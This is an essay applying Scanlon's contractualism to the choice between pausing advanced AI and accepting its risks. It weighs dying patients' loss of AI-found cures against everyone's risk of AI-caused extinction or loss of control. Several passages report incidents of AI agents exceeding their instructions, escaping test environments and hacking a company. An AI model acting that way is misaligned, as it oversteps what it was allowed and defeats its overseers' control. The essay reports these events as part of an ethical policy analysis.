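# Contractualist complaints against AI risk and against AI pauses

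## The choice between AI risk and a pause, and the contractualist test

A government deciding whether to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence must justify its choice to two people with opposite interests. One is a patient who dies of a disease during the halt, and whom a cure found with more advanced AI would have saved. The other is a healthy person who dies when there is no halt, because companies keep building more capable systems and lose control of them, and the systems kill everyone. Neither person agreed to the policy, and each can object that it led to their death.

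Contractualism is a moral theory about objections of this kind. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave it its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. A policy has to be justifiable to each person separately, so a government cannot defend it to the person who loses most simply by showing that people benefit overall. This makes AI policy difficult, because somebody's life is at stake whichever way the government decides.

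### What a pause would be

Campaigners have used the word "pause" for quite different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted neither a ban on all AI research nor the withdrawal of products already on the market. Developers did not stop, and by 2025 they had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a training run), a scale that GPT-4 was the first to reach. The estimate is from the *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants states to prohibit superintelligence.

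Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, is also the target of a statement that the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures. Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global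 ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Both descriptions fit a prohibition with an exit condition and no end date. The missing date matters a good deal to patients because the number of people who fall ill during a pause depends on how long it lasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everybody, have made the most detailed proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would require states to ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the scale of GPT-4. States would also have to move every cluster of AI chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices into monitored facilities, and stop research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to build. As a last resort, a state could use force against a project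 that broke the rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty has no time limit, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

These drafts leave room for medical uses of AI. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, an international agency could authorize exceptions for medical technology by a two-thirds vote of its executive council. MIRI's November 2025 agreement, which starts with the United States and China, explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. Patients under a pause could therefore still get some help from AI, but they would lose whatever only more capable general systems could have found, and nobody knows how much that is.

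Companies' own halts are temporary and each binds only one company, so rivals keep working through them. Such halts can hardly delay a cure by much, and they probably do little about the danger from the industry as a whole. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months, and that OpenAI planned to resume once it was confident it had further safeguards and expected to halt again as new problems emerged. The first halt followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered some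 aspects of training and lasted two weeks, with the largest planned runs on hold for longer. Anthropic also stopped some of its training for a time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

AI companies make a similar point. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised to argue for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

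Governments have not adopted a long pause. During the UN General Assembly that month, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that humans must keep control of AI, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*, and a few days later, according to Condon, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which Barrett (2026) covered in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. As of late 2026, the US government, whose agreement a long pause most needs, opposes one.

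The pause over which the patient's and the healthy person's interests conflict resembles the 2025 proposals. It would bind all developers, last for years or until some safety condition is met, stop work on more capable general systems, and leave narrower tools in use. Going ahead means continuing development without such a pause.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's test applies to principles, which are general rules about what people may do. Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that an act is permissible only when it follows from a principle that no one can reasonably reject. To judge whether a government may let AI development go ahead, a contractualist therefore has to state a principle that would permit it. One candidate is that governments may allow a technology that carries some chance of killing everyone if it is also likely to yield important cures. A pause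 needs a principle too, perhaps that governments may stop a technology that would save some patients if stopping it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Anyone who would do badly under a principle has a reason to reject it, but the reason has to be personal. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, takes this to exclude impersonal reasons, such as the overall value of an outcome. The patient can therefore object that the pause would cost them their life, but not that it would make the world as a whole worse. Likewise, the healthy person can complain of their own death but not of the end of human history, if that is a loss to nobody in particular.

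Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on the alternatives and how those would affect other people. Nearly every rule is bad for somebody, so if any objection were enough to reject a rule, contractualism would forbid everything, including inaction. Philosophers call one person's objection to a policy a complaint, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose compared with the alternative. Rüger shows why the comparison matters with the example of a child who will die if doctors use one vaccine and will survive with a paralyzed leg if they use another. The child's complaint against the first vaccine is very strong, but weaker than it would be if the alternative were full health. Similarly, a healthy person's complaint against going ahead with AI development depends on how safe a pause would have made them, and a pause would not have made them perfectly safe.

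The last step is pairwise comparison, which weighs individual complaints against each other one at a time, without adding up those of different people. On the usual reading, from which both Steuwer and Rüger start, someone can reasonably reject a principle if their complaint against it is stronger than any complaint that anyone would have against some alternative. When every option burdens someone, the contractualist compares the strongest complaint against each option and looks for the option where that complaint is weakest.

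Majorities have no special standing in this procedure. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents in a US poll, which the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. That may be a good reason for a legislature to act, but it does not answer the complaint of a dying patient among the other 36 percent, or of one among the 64 percent who had not thought about what they might lose by waiting.

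### Why Scanlon does not add complaints together

Scanlon argues for comparing people one by one partly through an example, Transmitter Room, which Steuwer retells. Jones has had an accident at work in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Colleagues can save Jones only by interrupting the signal for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. Almost everyone agrees that the colleagues should cut the signal.

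Cost-benefit analysis has trouble reaching that verdict. An analyst values each effect of a decision, usually in money, and recommends the option with the highest total across everyone affected. Suppose the analyst values Jones's rescue at $100,000 and each viewer's fifteen minutes of football at ten cents. The two sides are equal at one million viewers. At five million, the football is worth $500,000, so the analyst would recommend leaving Jones on the floor. Putting a higher value on Jones's pain only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh it. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, has the same structure. Rüger illustrates it with a choice between saving one person, Ann, from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Utilitarians accept that enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life, which contractualists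 deny.

This refusal to add rests on an idea that philosophers call the separateness of persons. Having a tooth out today to avoid months of toothache is sensible because the same person suffers now and benefits later. In Transmitter Room, by contrast, Jones gets all of the pain and none of the football, and no viewer misses more than fifteen minutes of the match. The $500,000 total doesn't correspond to anything that happens in any one person's life. As Steuwer states the objection, utilitarians treat benefits and burdens that fall on different people as if they all belonged to one entity.

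The example favors Scanlon because the complaints in it are so unequal. A rule against ever adding complaints together looks much less attractive when many people each stand to lose nearly as much as the one person. Some philosophers therefore allow partial aggregation, which means adding together complaints that are close enough in strength to the strongest.

### Complaints about risk

Jones's colleagues also know exactly who will suffer what. Governments deciding about AI do not, and neither do most decision-makers. Rüger quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's observation that even someone who points a gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger is not certain to do harm, because the gun might misfire. Contractualists therefore need a way to measure complaints about harms that may never happen, and they have two. Suppose a city of a million people has buses that will kill one resident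 this year, but nobody knows which one.

Ex ante contractualists judge complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a harm counts for less the less likely it is to happen to that person. If a city's buses give each resident a one-in-a-million chance of death, each resident can complain only of that chance, which the convenience of the buses may well outweigh.

Ex post contractualists judge complaints by the positions people will occupy in the outcome, even if nobody yet knows who will occupy them. In the city example, the buses will kill a resident, and ex post contractualists give that resident's complaint the full weight of a death, however unlikely that resident was to be the one killed.

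Three probabilities describe what the patient and the healthy person have at stake. The first, p, is the amount by which a pause lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. For illustration, if that probability were 6 percent without a pause and 4 percent with one, p would be two percentage points. p is the reduction in risk rather than the whole risk because a pause may leave much of the danger in place. Developers may build the same systems after it ends, having learned only part of what they needed to know, and some may cheat while it lasts. If nobody learned anything during the pause and it only delayed the catastrophe, p would be close to zero.

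The second, c, is the chance that AI development without a pause would produce a cure in time for someone who would die during the pause. This definition already accounts for medical exceptions like those in the draft treaties, because a patient saved by a permitted diagnostic tool does not die during the pause. So c covers only cures that need the work a pause would stop. To arrive in time, a cure must be not only discovered but also tested, manufactured and delivered before the patient dies.

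The third, m, is a given person's chance of falling fatally ill during the pause and so needing that cure. For someone who already has a terminal diagnosis, m is at or near 1, while for a healthy 25-year-old facing a pause of a few years it is small. For nearly everyone, it rises as the pause gets longer.

A cost-benefit analyst could multiply p by the roughly eight billion people alive and c by the number who would die of disease during the pause, then base a recommendation on which product is larger. A contractualist has to consider what p means for one person and what c means for another. If the government goes ahead, every living person bears an additional chance p of being killed and can't avoid it by declining to use AI. If the government pauses, people will go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom, who likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition,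 puts the rate at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other causes. Those among them with an illness that more advanced AI might have cured lose a chance c of surviving it. As long as p and c are both above zero, a healthy person has a complaint against going ahead and a patient with such an illness has a complaint against a pause.

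## What a person exposed to AI catastrophe can object to

A healthy person's complaint against going ahead, measured before anyone knows the outcome, is p multiplied by what that person would lose in the catastrophe. With p at two percentage points, as before, a 25-year-old with about 60 years left to live loses 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 years of life on average, if the government goes ahead. A 75-year-old with 12 years left loses about three months. Both face the same p, because the catastrophe kills either everyone or no one, but the younger person has more to lose. If the systems that might kill everyone are 15 years away, the complaint of people who are now 80 is weaker still, because most of them will have died of something else by then.

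### What the person would lose

Years of life are the simplest loss to count, but a parent would also lose their children. Each child has a separate complaint, usually at least as strong as the parent's, and pairwise comparison does not allow adding the two together. Still, a parent has a personal interest in a child's survival, and a 75-year-old may care more about what happens to three grandchildren than about their own last 12 years. Counting only those years would understate that person's loss.

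Much of people's work also depends on others continuing to live. Someone who spends a career developing a vaccine has wasted most of the effort if everybody dies before using it. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters to us more than our own. In his doomsday scenario, a person lives out a normal life knowing that everyone else will die soon afterwards. He argues that this prospect would make it hard to treat anything else as mattering. The philosopher Toby Handfield similarly holds that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Contractualists can accept reasons of this kind because a ruined project is a loss to the person who pursued it. But Scheffler's argument is about people who know the end is coming. In a sudden catastrophe,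 nobody would experience that loss of purpose, although the vaccine would still go unused.

Some people already dread an AI catastrophe. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes putting his children to bed and worrying "in the pit of my stomach" about what future they can have. Dread is much milder than death, but people who feel it suffer whether or not the catastrophe happens, so p does not reduce their complaint. A pause would relieve the dread only in people who believed the pause was working.

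People might also survive but lose power. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count the first three as failures of humanity to survive, so an estimate of "existential risk" in their sense includes some futures in which most people live.

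Since p covers only a catastrophe that kills everyone, loss of control needs a separate probability. Suppose a pause lowers that probability by three percentage points, and a person thinks living under AI rule would be a tenth as bad as dying. This adds the equivalent of 0.3 points of death risk to the two points they already complain of. Someone who valued political freedom as highly as life would add all three points.

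### Estimates of the danger

Estimates of the danger vary enormously, partly because they cover different events and periods. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the risk of existential catastrophe well into double-digit percentages. He also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95 percent for annihilation.

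The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) reports a lower number from a survey in which the median AI researcher thought there was a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. That figure predates the rogue agents of 2026, and "extremely bad" also covers outcomes other than human extinction.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun regards talk of existential risk as ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. Torres, who is also skeptical, points out that each detail added to a story about how AI might kill everyone makes the story more believable but less probable, because more things have to happen exactly as told. This is a good reason to distrust any particular story, but it has little bearing on the total probability of all the ways things could go wrong, including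 those nobody has described.

Most of these figures are personal judgments, because nobody can calculate a frequency from past human extinctions. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a more orderly way to estimate the risk, based on four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If someone gives each safeguard an even chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. To get below one in a thousand, they would have to give each one a chance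 of more than 80 percent, which is why Cappelen and colleagues think that dismissing the risk takes unreasonable confidence.

A person can object to a danger that later turns out never to have existed. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that those who investigated concluded this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ordered the test didn't know that, and anyone alive in 1945 could have objected to the risk they took. A complaint about AI likewise depends on the evidence a government has when it decides.

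### How much of the danger a pause would remove

These estimates are of the total risk, while p is only the part that a pause would remove. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* measures a person's complaint, before the outcome is known, as the difference between how well they can expect to fare with a policy and without it, so only the risk that the policy changes can count. Suppose Yudkowsky is right that the danger is 95 percent, and a badly enforced pause would lower it to 94.5. A healthy person then has a weaker complaint against going ahead than in a much safer world where a pause would cut the danger from 3 percent to 1. A pause can't remove more risk than there is, so if LeCun is right that there is almost none, p is close to zero.

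The four safeguards help explain where p might come from. The ban Cappelen and colleagues have in mind lasts thousands of years, so a pause of a few years doesn't qualify. A pause can help mainly by giving researchers time to work on AI systems' goals and on ways to detect dangerous systems. Suppose that scientific barriers have a 50 percent chance of failing, that the systems' goals then have a 40 percent chance of being dangerous, and that oversight then has a 30 percent chance of failing. With no lasting ban, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percent. If research during the pause lowers the last two probabilities to 32 and 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 4 percent, so p is two percentage points.

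p could even be negative. If careful developers stopped and careless ones kept going, the chance that oversight fails might rise from 30 to 40 percent, which would bring the total to 8. The healthy person would then have a complaint against the pause instead of against going ahead.

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a ban would hold. Governments would have to agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, each would still want the benefits of more advanced systems, and no participant in a race can stop it alone. It is also hard to say which systems a ban should cover. In response to the common worry about China, Häggström argues that its leaders are unlikely to be keener than American leaders to destroy the world. That's a fair point if Chinese leaders believe the danger is large. A leader who agrees with LeCun that it is small has no such reason to stop, and might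 see an opportunity in everyone else's pause.

A pause might also come at the wrong time. Aaronson argues in *AI safety*, a GPT-4-era blog post, that a slightly dangerous AI could presumably be recognized before it was too late. The case for stopping early therefore depends on a "sharp turn", a sudden jump from one model to the next that brings a danger nobody had seen. Without one, people could wait for warning signs and pause then. Warning signs have since appeared, including the agents that escaped their test environments in July 2026, so the argument now gives much less reason to wait.

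If companies kept buying faster chips during a pause, they could train much larger models as soon as it ended, leaving safety researchers less time to study the intermediate ones. A simple ban on large training runs would not address this problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty partly does, because it also controls chips and research.

Restrictions can also cause the kind of harm they were meant to prevent. Aaronson's example is nuclear power. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, they increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a 2023 post, Aaronson gave about a 2 percent probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that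 it would play a central part in saving humanity. If AI could prevent other catastrophes, a pause would take away that protection, and a healthy person has to subtract the loss from the risk they object to. If that risk, p, is two percentage points and the lost protection is half a point, they can object to the remaining 1.5 points.

These arguments seem strongest against a pause that few countries join, or one in which nobody does much safety research. They don't establish that p is zero for a worldwide pause of the kind proposed in 2025. But no one has shown that governments could enforce such a pause for years, and a healthy person who complains about going ahead assumes they could.

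### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström uses a hypothetical taxi ride to argue that AI companies are taking an unacceptable risk. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström thinks a company about to release a powerful new model should show even more restraint, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of disaster, billions of lives are at stake instead of four, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask permission.

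Declining is easy in the taxi because it removes the entire risk and takes only five minutes. A pause removes only p, and some people may die because of it. Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack. Her chance of surviving is 60 percent if the driver jumps and the taxi lands safely, and 40 percent if they wait for the bridge. Jumping gives her 0.99 × 60, or about 59 percent overall, so she can complain that waiting lowers her chance of survival by 19 percentage points, while each of the others can complain that jumping lowers theirs by one. It is no longer obvious that the driver should wait. Häggström acknowledges that a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but his case is as persuasive as it is because no passenger needs anything on the other side.

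Häggström also accepts that some risks are too small to object to. He would let the driver's maneuver pass if it had a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing everyone, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. A one-in-a-million chance that a model kills all eight billion people is harder to judge. It amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he takes very seriously but doesn't treat as decisive, because theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A contractualist who judges complaints before the outcome is known doesn't need that multiplication, because each person can object to their own one-in-a-million chance of death, just as a resident of the city with the buses can.

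Aaronson's February 2023 post *Should GPT exist?* defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 percent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk below which someone would see no good reason to halt AI development. Aaronson later explained that his 2 percent was not a prediction, as some readers had thought, although his separate estimate of the danger was about the same. By September 2026 he was writing that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization, but he did not give a new figure for the risk he would accept.

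A Faust parameter can measure how much risk one person would accept for themselves, but a contractualist has to justify that risk to people who would choose differently. Someone who would love to know what preceded the Big Bang might accept a 2 percent chance of death to find out. A neighbor who doesn't much care would face the same risk for little in return. A dying patient might accept a much higher risk, because they have more to gain than an answer about the Big Bang.

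Even if people agree to accept a 2 percent risk, the total risk will be much higher if that limit applies to each model separately. Häggström points out that if the risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one too, and for every model that a rival company releases. If each release carries a risk r, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 2 percent, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving 10 releases, a 49 percent chance of surviving 35, and a 13 percent chance of surviving 100. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 percent, developers would have to hold each one to about 0.06 percent, or roughly one in 1,700.

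This calculation assumes that each release carries a new 2 percent risk, regardless of how earlier releases turned out. If all the models share a single flaw that would have shown itself at the first release, then surviving that release is good evidence about the rest, and the total risk could stay near 2 percent. But later models are also more capable, so the risk from each could just as well grow. It is unclear which assumption is closest to the truth, but a company that approves each model separately isn't adding up the risk under any of them.

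Accumulated risk matters especially to contractualists because Scanlon's test applies to principles. A principle that lets companies release any model with a risk of up to 2 percent permits all 35 releases, so a healthy person can object to the combined 51 percent chance of dying. If research during a pause halved the risk of each release to 1 percent, the chance of surviving all 35 would rise from 49 to 70 percent, and p would be 21 percentage points.

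### People who will never exist

Extinction would also prevent the births of future people. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom, conservative by Bostrom's standards, that there could be 10¹⁶ of them on Earth. If they count, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. But Häggström calls this argument an impractical detour, since AI may kill people who are alive now. Most contractualists have the more basic objection that people who never exist have no complaints.

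Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On her view, wronging someone means failing to take their interests into account, and a person must exist to have interests. If following a principle means that a person is never created, nobody exists to bear that burden.

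It follows that if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered for it, the resulting extinction would not be wrong. An AI catastrophe would be wrong because of what it did to the people it killed. Torres therefore places contractualism among the views on which only the process of going extinct matters morally. A person killed in a catastrophe loses their life whether it leaves a few thousand survivors or none. The difference matters to their complaint mainly because it determines whether anyone remains to carry on what they cared about.

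Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns considers burdens but not benefits. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If humanity survives, future people will be glad to be alive, and Beard and Kaczmarek think those people's interests give us a reason to create them. Conversely, they add, almost everyone would accept that a person whose life is nothing but suffering can complain of having been created, even though the alternative was not to exist. To avoid the conclusion that everyone must have as many children as possible, they suggest claims to existence could be weaker than the claims of people who already exist.

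A defender of Finneron-Burns can answer that the suffering person exists and so can complain, while the happy person who was never born cannot. But even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, their point has little effect on the choice between AI risk and a pause, because complaints are compared pairwise. Each possible person would have a single complaint, and if claims to existence count for less, it would normally be weaker than that of a 25-year-old alive today. However many such complaints there are, they don't make the strongest complaint against going ahead any stronger. They could make a difference only if contractualists added complaints together, or gave full weight to the claim of a possible person whose life would be far longer and better than anyone's today.

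The complaints of people not yet born are harder to establish. A child born in 2030 who dies in a catastrophe in 2035 has lost something, but a pause would change when couples meet and conceive, so that child might never have existed under one. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Curran sets it aside by assuming that future people have the same sort of complaints as present ones. The healthy person's complaint doesn't depend on that assumption, because that person is already alive or will exist whatever the government decides.

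In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that the happiness that unborn people would have had gives us no reason to prevent extinction, but he thinks the loss of humanity would matter in itself. He holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a culture may be. On his view, the right response to something with final value is to want it to last, provided it flourishes.

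Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks how much this extra value is worth. Imagine a future in which everyone's life is just barely worth living, and change the lives one by one until all are just barely not worth living. The future starts out better than extinction and presumably ends up worse. If it stops being better as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones, then the final value of humanity makes no more difference than a single slightly bad life. If it stops later, Frick needs a reason to put the boundary at that life rather than the next, and Fanciullo doubts that he could find one. This argument may prove too much, since hardly anyone can say exactly how much suffering a great work of art is worth, yet people don't usually conclude that art has no value. A government choosing whether to pause AI is also unlikely to be near that boundary.

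Frick's argument is limited in a different way, because it appeals to the final value of humanity, an impersonal reason that Scanlon's test excludes. If a government told a dying patient to go without a cure so that humanity could continue, it might be giving an excellent reason, but it would not be answering the patient's complaint with another person's complaint.

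## What a patient who dies waiting can object to

A person's complaint against a pause, measured before anyone knows the outcome, is m × c × the years of life a cure would give them. For most people this is tiny. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old faces a five-year pause, m is 0.2 percent, c is 10 percent, and a cure would restore the full 60 years they expected to live. They lose 0.002 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.012 years on average, or about four days. If the government goes ahead instead and p is two percentage points, they lose 1.2 years on average.

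Someone with a terminal diagnosis is in a very different position, because m is close to 1. If a cure would give a 50-year-old patient another 30 years, that patient loses 30 × c years to the pause. When c is 4 percent, this comes to 1.2 years, as much as the healthy 25-year-old stands to lose from going ahead. For a 30-year-old patient with 50 years to gain, the loss is the same when c is 2.4 percent. Patients like these also have little to fear from an AI catastrophe several years away, since it could kill them only if a cure had saved them first. The strength of their complaint therefore depends mostly on c.

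### How soon a cure could arrive

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, as Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to full approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda now owns. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027.

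Zasocitinib works well against psoriasis. In Takeda's two final-stage trials, 33 and 25 percent of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 percent of those on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*. But psoriasis is rarely fatal, and how much AI contributed to the discovery is debatable. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to find the compound, and its head of research would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even a drug that succeeded at every stage will have taken about seven years to reach the FDA's decision.

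Rentosertib is closer to what a dying patient needs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The final-stage trial began in September 2026 and is planned to include about 320 patients in China. AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the estimated date for its main results. Many people who have the disease today will die before then, but their deaths would not count against a pause, because Insilico already has the drug and can keep testing it while frontier training is stopped.

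Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got past an early trial, as Bilodeau reports. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs that it worked did not hold up. Fortune (2025) reports that by September of that year investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that promised to speed up drug development with AI, and that 75 of their drugs or vaccines had entered trials.

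According to FDA figures for drugs in general, about 70 percent of candidates pass phase 1, which tests safety and dosage in a small group. Of those, 33 percent pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30 percent of those that remain pass phase 3, the large trials that come before approval. A drug entering phase 1 therefore has a 6 or 7 percent chance of passing all three.

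AI-discovered molecules succeed more often in phase 1 trials. Dubach cites a 2024 analysis that found success rates of 80 to 90 percent, against a historical average of 40 to 65 percent. But raising the phase 1 rate from 70 to 85 percent, with no change in the later phases, would raise a drug's overall chance of success only from about 6.4 to 7.7 percent. One explanation, from the economics publication ProMarket, is that a drug can fail because of a flaw in the molecule or in the biological idea behind it, and AI has largely solved the first problem but made little progress on the second.

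This record probably understates what more advanced AI could do. Trials are slow, so the drugs now in them come from tools several years old, and the AI systems of late 2026 are far more capable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, once companies have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei thinks they could have one as soon as late 2026, or a few years later. Such systems might well get the biology right more often. Companies would still have to show that a drug works in people, and phase 3 alone takes one to four years. Even Bostrom, who expects superintelligence to cure all diseases, doubts that systems just short of it would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients around the world.

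For a patient with two years to live, c is therefore likely to be small. Suppose more advanced AI has a 30 percent chance of producing a promising drug for her disease within a year. She has a one in ten chance of getting into a trial and receiving the drug instead of a placebo, and the drug has a one in three chance of working. Then c is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 1 percent. Now suppose another patient would die in the ninth year of a ten-year pause. If AI has a 60 percent chance of finding a drug early on, and the drug has a one in three chance of passing its trials and reaching him in time, c is 20 percent. These numbers are guesses, but c clearly grows with the time a patient has left, so long pauses produce much stronger complaints than short ones.

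Many of the people who lose most from a pause would die after it ended. A five-year pause starting in 2027 might delay a cure from 2038 to 2043, and the people who died of the disease in between would have survived if there had been no pause. Most of them are healthy today and don't know they will need the cure. Their complaint has the same form as the patient's, except that m and c cover the years in which the cure is late instead of the years of the pause.

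### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom has made the most detailed argument that people alive today should want superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since without superintelligence everyone now alive will still die, most of them within a few decades.

Bostrom rejects the common comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is deciding whether to have a bypass operation. The patient's risk of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but it adds up, and without surgery they can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it succeeds, they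 gain many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on how risky the surgery is, how fast the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during each year of delay.

The comparison works well for a person who is dying anyway, but less well for the healthy 25-year-old, because no surgeon would operate on a healthy person to save another patient.

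Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

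(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

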